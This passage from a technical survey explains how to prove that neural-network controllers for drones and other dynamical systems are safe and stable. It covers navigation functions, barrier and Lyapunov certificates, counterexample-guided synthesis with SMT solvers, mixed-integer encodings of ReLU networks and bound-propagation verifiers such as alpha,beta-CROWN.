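In 1990 Koditschek and Rimon showed how to get as close to global convergence as the obstruction allows. Their *navigation function* φ is smooth, has its only minimum at the target, and takes the same maximum value on every wall and obstacle. Its other flat points must be non-degenerate, which rules out flat regions. The robot moves downhill on φ, with u = −∇φ.

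For the drone in a room of radius 4 around the target, with the pillar's centre at c = (2, 0), one such function is

φ(x) = |x|² / (|x|² + β(x)), where β(x) = (16 − |x|²)(|x − c|² − 0.25).

The factor β is zero on the wall and the pillar, so φ equals 1 there. The only flat point of φ other than the target is a saddle at about (3.28, 0). Every start on the segment from (2.5, 0) to (4, 0) leads to the saddle, and every other start leads to the target. Control theorists call this *almost global* convergence, because the set of failing starts has zero area. For several round pillars, β has one factor per pillar and the denominator becomes (|x|²ᵖ + β)^(1/p). Koditschek and Rimon proved that a large enough p removes all unwanted minima, provided the pillars don't touch each other or the wall.

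Starts near the segment reach the target, but slowly. Close to the saddle, the drone's sideways offset takes about 11 seconds to grow tenfold, so a drone that starts a millimetre off the line stays near the saddle for about half a minute. This delay grows without limit as the initial offset shrinks. A verifier cannot cover all the starts that reach the target with one RWA certificate, because such a certificate implies a single time bound for all the starts it covers.

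### Ways around the obstruction, and what they cost a verifier

The simplest remedy is to shrink the initial set. The barrier B = x₁² − 3x₂² − 1 from the previous section is positive on the pillar and in a wedge that widens behind it. With u = −x, every trajectory that starts where B ≤ 0 is safe and converges. Ordinary certificates are enough to prove this, but the proof no longer covers a drone that a gust has blown into the wedge.

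Switching between modes restores convergence from every safe start. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) guarantees this for a point mass in any number of dimensions, using one mode that heads for the target and another that goes round an obstacle. The controller should store its current mode, because otherwise small sensor errors near a dividing line could switch it back and forth and hold the drone there. A verifier then has to check every mode and every switch, and also rule out infinitely many switches in a finite time. An ordinary ReLU network can't implement such a jump by itself, but its outputs can select among modes.

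Memory helps only if it can store a discrete choice, such as "go north". A recurrent network that updates its memory continuously and always starts from the same internal state also fails in the ring-of-drones example, as does a continuous controller that changes with time. Each memory variable also adds a dimension to the region that the verifier must cover.

Randomness is the least familiar option. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (Elamvazhuthi, 2026) combines a pull toward the target, −αx, with random inputs of strength |x|². In the plane, at distance r from the target, the expected rate of change of ½|x|² is −αr² + 2r⁴. This is negative while r² < α/2, so a drone close to the target tends to settle. Farther out, the noise never fades, and it brings the drone into any small disc around the target in finite expected time. If the drone leaves again,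 the noise brings it back for another chance to settle. The drone therefore converges with probability one from every starting point in any bounded, connected region with a smooth boundary.

The verifier now has to bound expected values, and the guarantee gives no practical limit on how long the system takes to settle. In Elamvazhuthi's simulations with a non-convex obstacle, some runs stayed trapped for a long time, though stronger noise helped. The model also assumes that the system reflects off obstacles without damage, which is true of few drones.

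### One function for both tasks

In 2016 Romdlony and Jayawardhana proposed a merged function, W, with stricter conditions than the CLBF defined in the previous section. W is defined on the whole space and grows without limit in every direction. It is positive on the unsafe set, and at every safe state except the target some input makes it decrease. The safe states where W > 0 must also lie at a distance from the unsafe set.

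Braun and Kellett objected that no such function W exists when the unsafe set is bounded, as every pillar is. If W existed, it would be positive inside the pillar and at most zero just outside, so a drone whose controller always lowers W could never enter. The same controller would also bring the drone to the target from every safe start, which is impossible by the ring argument.

Meng and colleagues add that the separation condition forces W to be zero along the whole edge of the unsafe set. Mestres and Cortés conclude that W cannot exist for any unbounded safe set with an edge. Even a single, infinitely long straight wall across the plane rules out W, because the level sets of W are bounded. Unlike the pillar, such a wall doesn't make the task itself impossible, since a drone on one side can fly straight to its target. The problem is only in the definition of W.

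The idea still works for bounded safe sets. Assuming some regularity near the target, Quartz and colleagues prove that a merged function whose sublevel set is exactly the safe set exists if and only if some strictly compatible CLF–CBF pair does. Strict compatibility requires an input that satisfies both functions' conditions only at points on the edge of the safe set. Their construction starts from a Lyapunov function V for a safe closed loop and divides V(x) by the value of V where the trajectory through x crosses the edge. For example, take dx/dt = −x with the safe interval from −2 to 1. No sublevel set of x² equals this asymmetric interval, but the construction gives W = x² for x ≥ 0 and W = x²/4 for x < 0, which equals 1 at both ends.

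Mestres and Cortés state a broader existence theorem for bounded safe sets. It requires one controller that pushes the system strictly inward at the edge of the safe set and another that stabilises the target from every safe start. As written, the room with a pillar also meets these conditions, because u = −x stabilises the target even though it sends some paths through the pillar. The theorem would then contradict their own result on bounded obstacles, so it needs an extra assumption that excludes holes in the safe set.

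### When a certificate must exist

Converse theorems run from the behaviour to the certificate. Meng and colleagues consider dx/dt = f(x) + d with any disturbance |d| ≤ δ. Suppose every run from the initial set converges to a bounded target set A, which is asymptotically stable, and avoids a closed unsafe set. Then a smooth function V exists that is zero exactly on A and satisfies

∇V(x) · (f(x) + d) ≤ −V(x)

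for every allowed d. It covers all the starts from which the claim holds and grows without limit toward the edge of that region. The theorem includes δ = 0, so it applies to a neural closed loop without disturbances and requires no safety margin.

Reach-and-stay tasks require a gap between the disturbances the system can tolerate and those the theorem covers. If the system completes such a task under disturbances up to δ, Meng and colleagues guarantee a function that certifies it only for disturbances up to some smaller δ′, which can be arbitrarily close to δ. Their example is dx/dt = −x + x² + d with δ = 0.25. Runs start between −1 and −0.9, must end up between −0.25 and 0.5, and must never reach 0.6. Under the worst disturbance the velocity is (x − 0.5)², so runs approach 0.5 but never pass it, and the task succeeds. However, a run starting just above 0.5 enters the unsafe set. Any valid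 function would have to cover such states too, so none exists for δ = 0.25.

Barrier certificates also need some margin. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) proves that one exists if the system stays safe under small disturbances, the set of safe states is bounded, and the initial and unsafe sets don't touch. An undamped spring, dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁, shows why robustness matters. Its runs circle the origin forever, so those that start within distance 1 of the origin never reach distance 1.5. But a barrier with Ḃ < 0 wherever B = 0 would make the region B ≤ 0 flow strictly into itself, which is impossible because the motion preserves area. The system isn't robustly safe, since small repeated pushes in time with the oscillation would eventually drive the spring past 1.5.

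None of this produces a certificate. Meng and colleagues describe their theorems as non-constructive, and the theorems put no limit on how complicated the function may be.

### Checking that one input satisfies both conditions

*Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a direct test of whether a CLF and a CBF are compatible, for systems with polynomial equations in which the inputs enter linearly. At each state of such a system, the CLF condition, the CBF condition and the input limits are linear inequalities in the input u. By Farkas' lemma, these inequalities have no common solution exactly when some nonnegative combination of them cancels u and leaves a contradiction.

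The conflict at (2.5, 0) from the previous section is an example. If V = |x|² has to fall at least at rate V, the two conditions there are

5u₁ ≤ −6.25 and −u₁ ≤ 0.

The first plus five times the second gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −6.25. Dai and colleagues treat the weights in this combination as extra variables and use a solver to try to prove that no state in the region yields a contradiction for any weights. An algebraic theorem, the Positivstellensatz, makes this test exact in principle, but the exact test can require very large polynomials. They therefore use a smaller sum-of-squares program, which can prove that a pair is compatible but may fail to do so even when the pair is compatible.

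The check took 0.05 seconds for a two-variable toy system and 213 seconds for a quadrotor with 13 state variables. Alternating this check with updates to V and h also enlarged the region where both conditions can hold. For the toy system, a V and h built separately with an earlier method were incompatible in part of the region. The quadrotor's only obstacle was flat ground half a metre below the target, which puts no hole in the space. The quadrotor example shows that the check can handle a realistic number of state variables, but it doesn't test the difficulty that a pillar creates.

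A CBF and a CLF can be incompatible even when the safe set has no hole. Mestres and Cortés give a planar system that can move only along the straight line through its current state and the target. At one point on the edge of the safe set, this line leaves the set in both directions. Standing still there is safe and moving toward the target is stabilising, so a CBF and a CLF both exist, but no controller can both keep the system safe and stabilise it from that point.

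### What a failed search can mean

When a search finds no certificate, the claim may simply be false. Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, developed tests that can reveal this before anyone spends computing time on a search. One of their examples is a standard model related to vehicles that cannot slide sideways:

dx₁/dt = u₁, dx₂/dt = u₂, dx₃/dt = x₂u₁ − x₁u₂

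Suppose a continuous controller made the velocity point strictly inward everywhere on the boundary of a ball. Subtracting a small enough constant vector (0, 0, ε), with ε ≠ 0, from the velocity would leave it pointing inward. Because the ball's Euler characteristic is 1, and so nonzero, the altered velocity would be zero somewhere in the ball, and the controller would produce a velocity of exactly (0, 0, ε) there. But that requires u₁ = u₂ = 0, which makes dx₃/dt zero instead of ε. Therefore, no continuous controller for this system can have a strict safety certificate for the ball. Kvalheim and Koditschek suggest discontinuous or time-varying control for such systems.

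The claim may also be true even if the chosen class of functions contains no certificate for it. One example is the quadratic Lyapunov functions that failed for starts on either side of the pillar. The vehicle model is a more extreme example because it has no continuously differentiable CLF. *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input to State Stabilization* notes that it does have a continuous one, as does every system that some input can steer suitably to its target from anywhere.

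Sometimes a certificate's conditions are too strong. In *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe systems with Gaussian noise that almost surely leave a bounded safe set eventually. One common pair of conditions bounds the probability of staying safe forever. That probability is zero for these systems, so the conditions cannot prove anything useful about reaching the goal before leaving the safe set.

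Finally, the solver may fail to find or confirm a valid certificate even though one exists in the class. Higher-degree polynomials, smaller regions or more time can then produce a proof where the solver had returned "unknown".

A state that violates a candidate certificate's conditions refutes only that candidate. To refute the stable-while-avoid claim itself, we need a run from the initial set that hits an obstacle or fails to converge, and testing random flights will almost never find the segment behind the pillar. Solving f(x, π(x)) = 0 for equilibria other than the target is more direct. In the walled room with a pillar, a second equilibrium must exist if the controller is continuous, stabilises the target and always turns the drone back from the wall and the pillar. If that equilibrium lies in the initial set, the stable-while-avoid claim is false and no certificate for it exists.

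## Proofs by exact solvers

A certificate is valid on a region if no state there violates its conditions. One way to prove this is to give the negated conditions to a program that either finds a violating state or proves that none exists. Most programs in this section work directly on the networks' formulas, without first replacing them with looser bounds. Their answers are precise, but they can only handle small networks and few dimensions.

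### A loop of guesses and counterexamples

Such a program can only check a certificate, so something else has to propose one. *Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS) uses ordinary network training for this and retrains whenever the check fails. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, applied it to neural barrier certificates. Fossil, the tool of Edwards and colleagues, applies it to all seven specifications. For a barrier certificate, the loop runs as follows:

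1. Draw sample states from the initial set, the unsafe set and the region around them.
2. Train the network B, and the controller if there is one to learn, to reduce the violations at the samples. Almost no sample lies exactly on the surface B = 0, so the loss tests Ḃ at the samples in a thin band around it.
3. Round the weights to a few digits, which keeps the solver's work manageable, and write out B and Ḃ as explicit formulas.
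4. Negate the certificate conditions and run a solver to look for a state that satisfies the negation.
5. If the solver finds one, add it to the samples, along with random points near it and worse violations found by following the gradient. Then return to step 2.

The negation in step 4 is

(x ∈ I and B(x) > 0) or (x ∈ U and B(x) ≤ 0) or (B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) ≥ 0).

Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the conditions hold at every state and the loop ends with a proof. Rounding the weights does not invalidate the proof, because the solver checks the rounded network.

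The drone with u = −x again starts within 0.5 metres of (0, 2) and must avoid the pillar of radius 0.5 at (2, 0). Suppose training first produces B = x₁ − x₂ + 1. This is at most −0.29 on the initial disc and at least 2.29 on the pillar, so the first two clauses have no solution. But on the line B = 0 the rate is Ḃ = x₂ − x₁ = 1, so every run that meets this line crosses it in the wrong direction, from negative to positive B. The loss may not reflect this violation if no sample lies in the band around the line. Peruffo and colleagues found that training tends to lower the loss by moving the band to where there are no samples.

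The solver would return a state such as (0, 1), where B = 0 and Ḃ = 1. Retraining with that state and its neighbours might then give the candidate B = x₁ − x₂ − 1. This B is at most −2.29 on the initial disc and at least 0.29 on the pillar. The third clause requires both x₁ − x₂ = 1 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0, which no state satisfies, so the candidate is a valid certificate.

A solver's proof covers only the formula it is given. Peruffo and colleagues required Ḃ ≤ 0 where B = 0, so the last clause of the negated formula has Ḃ > 0. The function B = x³ from the section on certificates passes this check, even though the system in that example crosses into the region where B is positive. The same function fails Fossil's stricter formula.

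When Fossil also learns a controller, it adds a loss term that rewards velocities pointing toward the origin. On six reach-type benchmarks with control inputs, this raised the share of successful runs from 80% to about 97% and cut the mean time from 10.6 to 7.1 seconds. The term would help less if a pillar stood between a drone and the origin, because the drone would have to fly sideways first.

Nothing guarantees that the loop ends. Fossil gives up after 25 rounds, or after 100 for specifications that need two functions.

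### Solving formulas over the real numbers

The solvers in this loop are usually *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers. One part of an SMT solver uses the formula's "and" and "or" structure to select a combination of equations and inequalities. Another part checks whether that combination has a solution in real numbers.

Z3 does the second job with exact algebra on polynomials. In principle it can settle any question about a polynomial plant and a polynomial certificate, but its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. It cannot handle the sine in a pendulum's equation or the tanh in many networks. Peruffo and colleagues mostly gave their networks polynomial activation functions, partly so that the solver could process the resulting formulas.

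dReal handles both by working with intervals. Consider V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², the Lyapunov function for the cart on a damped spring, and the box where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and −0.5. The two squares each lie between 0.25 and 1, and the product between −1 and −0.25. Adding the limits puts V between −0.5 and 1.75, which doesn't settle whether V is positive. The true minimum is 0.25, but interval arithmetic treats the three terms as if they could reach their extremes independently. Halving both sides of the box gives four smaller boxes, and the same calculation proves V > 0 on three of them. Halving the sides of the fourth box settles the rest.

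An interval calculation can overestimate the range of a function but never misses a value, so a box that passes contains no violation. If every box passes, dReal returns "unsat", which is a proof. If a box still fails when it has become very small, dReal returns it as "δ-sat", meaning that a state in it satisfies the negated conditions after they are loosened by a tolerance δ, though it may not satisfy them exactly. With δ = 10⁻⁴, the violation V ≤ 0 becomes V ≤ 10⁻⁴. For the drone's V = |x|², every state within a centimetre of the target satisfies this, so dReal may return one as a counterexample although V is a valid Lyapunov function. dReal can therefore produce false counterexamples but not false proofs. In CEGIS, a false counterexample wastes a round of training and can keep the loop running forever.

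### The missing ball around the equilibrium

For a Lyapunov function, these false alarms are unavoidable near the equilibrium, where V and V̇ vanish, however small the boxes. The cart's V has the same shape at every scale, so a ring half as far from the equilibrium needs as many boxes, each half the size, and no finite number of boxes reaches the centre. Users of dReal therefore exclude a small ball around the equilibrium and verify the conditions outside it. In an example from the Fossil software, the region has radius 1 and the ball has radius 0.01. Barrier certificates rarely need this, since their conditions don't have to reach equality at an equilibrium.

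Proving convergence then takes a second argument that covers the ball. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, from August 2026, uses the linearised closed loop. Near the equilibrium the motion is dz/dt = Az plus a remainder that shrinks like |z|². If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, a quadratic function zᵀPz satisfies

d(zᵀPz)/dt ≤ −(λ − K|z|)|z|²,

where λ > 0 comes from A and P, and K measures how strongly the closed loop curves. The function falls while |z| < λ/K. If the excluded ball fits inside one of its sublevel sets within that radius, the two proofs join up and every run from the outer sublevel set converges.

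The paper tests this on two systems with three state variables: the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, and an iron ball levitated by a magnet. The controller and the Lyapunov function each have 80 tanh neurons, so unlike most of Fossil's controllers, these are nonlinear. Before each call to dReal, the method runs faster searches for violations, with extra samples at the edge of the excluded ball, where dReal often fails. With δ = 10⁻⁴, dReal verified the conditions outside a ball of radius 0.1 for the Lorenz system and 0.04 for the levitation system, in units scaled so that each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. The linear argument allowed radii up to 0.83 and 0.062, respectively.

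The inner half of that proof is weaker than the outer half, because the paper estimates K from the largest curvature at sampled states inside the ball instead of bounding it. The paper then uses the same K outside the ball. An interval bound on the curvature over a somewhat larger ball would fix this. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, instead build the quadratic part into the certificate from the start. Their V is the square of a network's output plus xᵀPx, and they choose P from bounds on the derivatives of f so that V must fall near the equilibrium. dReal then only has to check states farther away.

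### What Fossil has proved

Edwards and colleagues ran Fossil on 26 benchmarks with ten random seeds each. Four of the benchmarks are stable-while-avoid (SWA) tasks, which require both convergence and avoidance of the unsafe set:

| States | Control inputs | Hidden neurons in V | Hidden neurons in B | Successful runs | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 90% | 2.46 s | 12.10 s |
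| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 + 5 | 100% | 0.27 s | 0.39 s |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 90% | 0.20 s | 0.58 s |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 90% | 19.81 s | 103.49 s |

The times cover only the successful runs. Each success proves the full SWA claim for every state in the initial set, apart from the small ball if the solver was dReal. In Edwards and colleagues' comparison of automated, sound methods for continuous-time systems, Fossil 2.0 is the only one listed that supports SWA.

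These problems are nevertheless very small. Two of the four have no control input, so the tool only had to find certificates for a fixed closed loop. In the other two, the learned controller is linear, as it is throughout the 26 benchmarks except in one safety task, which uses a tanh controller. *Fossil 2.0*, the paper on the software (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), adds that every control network in the benchmarks had one hidden layer with fewer than ten neurons. A network with linear activations is equivalent to a matrix, so Fossil's results provide little evidence about neural controllers, though they provide a lot about neural certificates.

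The solver usually takes most of the time on harder tasks. In the slowest SWA benchmark, training took an average of 2.7 of the 19.8 seconds. In a region-of-attraction task with three states and three inputs, training took 0.03 of the 39 seconds. In a safety benchmark with eight states, 70% of runs succeeded and the mean time was 52 seconds, but the barrier was a flat surface because its activation functions were linear.

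### ReLU networks as mixed-integer programs

A ReLU network can be rewritten so that an optimiser can find its worst case exactly. Suppose a neuron's input y is known to lie between −3 and 5, and let z = max(y, 0) be its output. Add a second variable s and a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

y = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ 5a, 0 ≤ s ≤ 3(1 − a).

If a = 1, then s = 0 and z = y, so the neuron is on. If a = 0, then z = 0 and y = −s, so it is off. Everything except the switch a is linear. A neuron needs no switch if its input cannot change sign in the region, and intervals like the ones above are enough to identify such neurons.

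For a discrete-time system, the verifier writes the controller, the plant and two copies of V in this way, one copy for the current state and one for the next. It then maximises V(next state) − V(state) over the region. If the maximum is negative, V decreases everywhere in the region. If it is positive, the state that attains it is the worst counterexample, which is useful for training. To find the maximum, the optimiser first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an easy linear program and gives an upper bound on the maximum. If that bound isn't tight enough, the optimiser solves the problem once with one of the switches set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and splits further on other switches as needed.

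Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used this approach to train and verify neural controllers together with neural Lyapunov functions. By their account, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) had paired neural Lyapunov functions only with linear controllers, on simple systems. Dai and colleagues replaced the plant with a ReLU-type network fitted to simulated data, which made the closed loop piecewise linear. Their Lyapunov function V adds a term like |x₁| + |x₂| to a ReLU network, which gives it a sharp corner at the equilibrium instead of a flat bottom. In principle, the optimiser can then check the whole region without leaving out a ball around the equilibrium.

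Dai and colleagues compared two ways of using the counterexamples: adding them to the training data, or adjusting the weights directly to reduce the worst violation. On deliberately small regions, the average times were as follows:

| System | States | Adding counterexamples | Reducing the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
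| Full quadrotor | 12 | no result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

Dai and colleagues suspect that a limited set of counterexamples covers too little of a twelve-dimensional space, so fixing one violation creates others elsewhere. Larger regions took much longer even for the small systems, up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the planar quadrotor. None of these tasks included obstacles, though they expected the same method to work for barrier functions.

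A newer study, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026), keeps the plant's own equations and encloses them between linear bounds on each of many small cells. The bounds come from α,β-CROWN. The encoding of the networks is still exact, but the plant is now slightly blurred, so a failed check may be a false alarm. The study also makes half of the proof unnecessary by using V = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where the network G is built so that

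|G(x) − G(y)| ≥ μ|x − y| for some μ > 0.

Such a V is positive away from the equilibrium for any weights, so the solver only has to check that V decreases. The square makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program, which is harder to solve than a mixed-integer linear one.

The extra computation per check was worthwhile on the study's first test system, an inverted pendulum. All five training runs passed at the first attempt, while the other neural designs needed between five and nine rounds on average. The certified region was on average 2.2 times as large as with a plain quadratic V, and the procedure took about four minutes on 14 parallel processes. On a path-tracking vehicle the advantage was small, and after the verified region was extended outward without retraining, the plain quadratic V had more than twice the certified area. Both systems have two states, and each controller has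 177 parameters. The verification excludes a small ball around the equilibrium, so according to the study it does not prove asymptotic stability.

### Exact checks of ReLU barriers in continuous time

In continuous time, a ReLU certificate is difficult to handle because it has creases where the gradient, and therefore Ḃ, is undefined. Some earlier verifiers assigned the ReLU a slope at its corner. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, object that this assumption isn't rigorous and derive a condition that doesn't need it.

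They write the safe set as h(x) ≥ 0, the sign convention of control barrier functions. A ReLU network divides the state space into flat-sided regions, and in each of them h is linear, h(x) = w·x + b. Ren and colleagues prove that, if the surface h = 0 is exactly the edge of the safe set, the set is forward invariant if and only if

w · f(x) ≥ 0

at every point of the surface in every region that the surface passes through. Regions that touch the surface only at a corner or a thinner edge don't matter. An earlier exact method also had to examine every combination of regions that meet at a crease, up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations for n regions.

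The algorithm starts with one initial state and one unsafe state, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a region that the surface passes through. It then moves across shared faces to neighbouring regions until it has followed the whole surface. Following one connected piece is enough if that piece encloses the initial set and excludes the unsafe set. In each region, the algorithm first uses a numerical optimiser, which is good at finding points where the inequality fails. If the system is nonlinear, it then uses dReal to prove that there are no such points.

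Ren and colleagues tested 24 barriers on four systems with two to six state variables, none of which required learning a controller. They proved 17 barriers valid and refuted the other seven. The earlier method verified five, all in two dimensions, and otherwise returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. Where both methods finished, the new one was faster in all but one case, by up to 30 times. The refutations are useful because an "unknown" leaves an engineer unsure whether to retrain the barrier or wait longer for the solver.

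### Sum-of-squares and quadratic constraints

Two older families of methods avoid case-by-case search by looking for an algebraic identity that settles all states at once. The cart's Lyapunov function is an example:

x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² = (x₁ + x₂/2)² + ¾x₂².

The right-hand side is plainly positive everywhere except at the origin. *Sum-of-squares* methods automate this step by writing a polynomial as mᵀQm, where m lists simpler terms such as x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, and searching for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues. This search is a convex problem called a semidefinite program, and solvers can optimise V's coefficients at the same time. To prove an inequality only on a region, the method adds polynomials that act as penalties outside it.

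The plant, the controller and the certificate must all be polynomials or have polynomial stand-ins, which excludes ordinary ReLU and tanh networks. The method can also fail on a true claim, because some positive polynomials aren't sums of squares. When it applies, it scales better than case-by-case search. With twelve states, Q has 91 rows for a polynomial of degree four and 1,820 for degree eight. The compatibility check for a 13-state quadrotor in the previous section used this kind of method. Peruffo and colleagues call such methods unsound because the solvers compute with rounded numbers, so the resulting identity holds only approximately. That seems fair for the raw output, but a separate exact check can sometimes repair it, although the computation this requires also grows quickly.

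*Quadratic-constraint* methods do accept ReLU networks, by forgetting most of what a neuron does. A neuron with input y and output z = max(y, 0) always satisfies z(y − z) = 0. Take the one-dimensional closed loop dx/dt = −x + z with z = max(x/2, 0), and V = x². Then V̇ = −2x² + 2xz. Adding twice the constraint, 2z(x/2 − z) = 0, gives

V̇ = −2x² + 3xz − 2z²,

which is negative for all x and z that aren't both zero. The proof never asks whether the neuron is on or off. For a large network, a semidefinite program finds the multipliers, one or more per neuron, and no branching is needed. In the standard form the plant must be linear, or linear plus terms with similar quadratic limits, and V is usually quadratic. Its sublevel sets are then ellipses or their higher-dimensional equivalents, which earlier failed to separate a pillar from starts on either side of it.

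### Why the cost grows so fast

Halving a box along every coordinate produces 4 smaller boxes in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve. An interval solver may have to do this repeatedly wherever a condition holds by only a small margin. Larger networks need even smaller boxes, because each layer adds to the overestimate. In a mixed-integer program, k neurons that could be either on or off allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. Good optimisers skip most of them, but Dai and colleagues still name this as their main obstacle. Edwards and colleagues say the same of SMT solvers, and note that the training half of the loop scales well.

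Running time also grows faster with network size in higher dimensions. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, going from 32 to 96 neurons in a single hidden layer multiplied the running time by 24 in two dimensions and by 89 in three. In four dimensions, going from 32 to 48 neurons multiplied it by 113. A barrier with only 20 neurons in six dimensions took about 5,100 times as long as one with 32 neurons in two. In higher dimensions, the surface h = 0 can pass through more regions, and each region needs its own check.

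The amount of computation required can even affect which system the proof is about. For the full quadrotor, Dai and colleagues had to accept a plant network with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times larger than for their other systems, because a more accurate network would have been too large for the optimiser. When they simulated the quadrotor with its original equations, V sometimes rose along a run, which the verified conditions rule out for the network model. The simulated quadrotor still always reached its target, but the proof does not guarantee this for the original equations. Edwards and colleagues suggest replacing the SMT solver with methods that compute guaranteed bounds on a network's output, which are somewhat less precise on each region but much faster.

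## Proofs by bounding the network over small regions

A program can prove that V falls throughout a box by showing that V̇ is at most some negative number there, such as −0.1, without computing V̇ exactly. Such bounds take little computation, and a graphics processor (GPU) can compute them for tens of thousands of boxes at once. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN rely on this speed to handle networks that the exact solvers can't.

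### Replacing each neuron with two lines

The interval arithmetic in dReal also works on neural networks, but it ignores that all the neurons depend on the same state. For example, the drone's controller for one coordinate x is u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals −x. If the drone holds this velocity for one second, it moves from x to x + u = 0, its target. If x lies between −1 and 2, then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(−x) between 0 and 1, so u lies between −2 and 1. Interval arithmetic then only shows that the new position x + u lies between −3 and 3.

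*Linear relaxation* encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead of two constants. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between ℓ and r, with ℓ < 0 < r. ReLU(z) never rises above the line through its endpoints,

r(z − ℓ)/(r − ℓ),

and never falls below the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. On [−1, 2] the upper line is (2/3)z + 2/3. If z cannot change sign, ReLU is itself a straight line and the bound is exact.

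For a lower bound on x + u, the term −ReLU(x) needs the upper line, because of the minus sign, and ReLU(−x) needs a lower line:

x + u ≥ x − (2/3)x − 2/3 − αx = (1/3 − α)x − 2/3

With α = 1/3 the x cancels, and the new position is at least −2/3. The same steps give an upper bound of 2/3. The range has shrunk from [−3, 3] to [−2/3, 2/3] because the lines still contain x, so terms in x can cancel. The bound depends on the slope, and α = 1 would give a lower bound of only −2. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes, which the verifier adjusts to tighten the bound. The β refers to extra multipliers that it optimises when it treats a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately.

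In a deeper network the calculation runs backward from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons.
2. For a lower bound, replace each neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Insert the layer's own weights, which turns the expression into a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons.
4. Repeat until only the state x remains.

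The result is a bound F(x) ≥ a·x + b that holds throughout the box, and the signs of a determine which corner of the box minimizes a·x + b. The lines for a hidden neuron depend on the range of its input, which the verifier finds by running the same procedure on the part of the network before that neuron. Li and colleagues note that one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

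The procedure works for any operation that straight lines or planes can bound from above and below. For example, if x and y are between 0 and 1, then xy is at least 0 and at least x + y − 1, and at most x and at most y. Sines, divisions and tanh have similar bounds. The verifier can therefore treat the plant, controller and certificate as one formula, without replacing the plant with a piecewise linear approximation.

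Continuous-time conditions also contain the gradient of V, so the verifier writes out the chain rule as additional operations and bounds those too. For a tanh network, these include the derivative 1 − tanh²(z), a bell-shaped curve. Combining existing bounds for tanh and for squares gives loose bounds on this curve, so *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* introduces bounds made directly from the curve's chords and tangents. Multiplying the gradient by the velocity still loses precision because both are known only within bounds. Discrete-time conditions avoid this product by comparing V at two successive states.

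### Splitting until the bounds are good enough

Consider the one-dimensional closed loop dx/dt = x² − 2x with V = x²/2. The chain rule gives

V̇ = x(x² − 2x) = x³ − 2x²,

and the task is to prove that this is negative for every x in [0.5, 1.5]. There x³ lies between 0.125 and 3.375, and 2x² lies between 0.5 and 4.5. Interval arithmetic therefore puts V̇ between −4.375 and 2.875, which is inconclusive.

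*Branch and bound* splits the interval and tries again. The halves [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5] have upper bounds of 0.5 and 1.375, which are still positive. Of the four quarters, only [1.25, 1.5] fails, with a bound of 0.25, and halving it completes the proof:

| Piece | Largest x³ | Smallest 2x² | Upper bound on V̇ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.422 | 0.500 | −0.078 |
| [0.75, 1] | 1.000 | 1.125 | −0.125 |
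| [1, 1.25] | 1.953 | 2.000 | −0.047 |
| [1.25, 1.375] | 2.600 | 3.125 | −0.525 |
| [1.375, 1.5] | 3.375 | 3.781 | −0.406 |

This took nine bound calculations, including the failed ones, but bounding each term with a straight line takes only one. On [0.5, 1.5], x³ stays below its chord 3.25x − 1.5, and −2x² stays below its tangent at x = 0.8, which is −3.2x + 1.28. Their sum is 0.05x − 0.22, so V̇ is at most −0.145 on the whole interval. The tangent at the midpoint x = 1 would have given an upper bound of 0.125, and the verifier would have had to split the interval.

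α,β-CROWN first searches for a violating state by following gradients, since finding one ends the task. It then tries to bound the whole region without splitting, and only after that starts branch and bound. A common rule is to split the coordinate for which slope times width is largest in the linear bound, because that coordinate contributes most to the uncertainty. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown".

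### Checking a sublevel set inside a box

α,β-CROWN works on boxes, but a Lyapunov proof concerns a sublevel set, whose shape depends on V. Requiring V to fall throughout a surrounding box can turn a true claim into a false one. In the example above, V̇ is positive for x > 2, so the condition fails on the box [−3, 3], even though every run that starts with V ≤ 1.125, meaning |x| ≤ 1.5, converges to zero. The verifier can instead check an "or" statement at every x in the box:

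V̇(x) < 0 or V(x) > c₂ or V(x) < c₁

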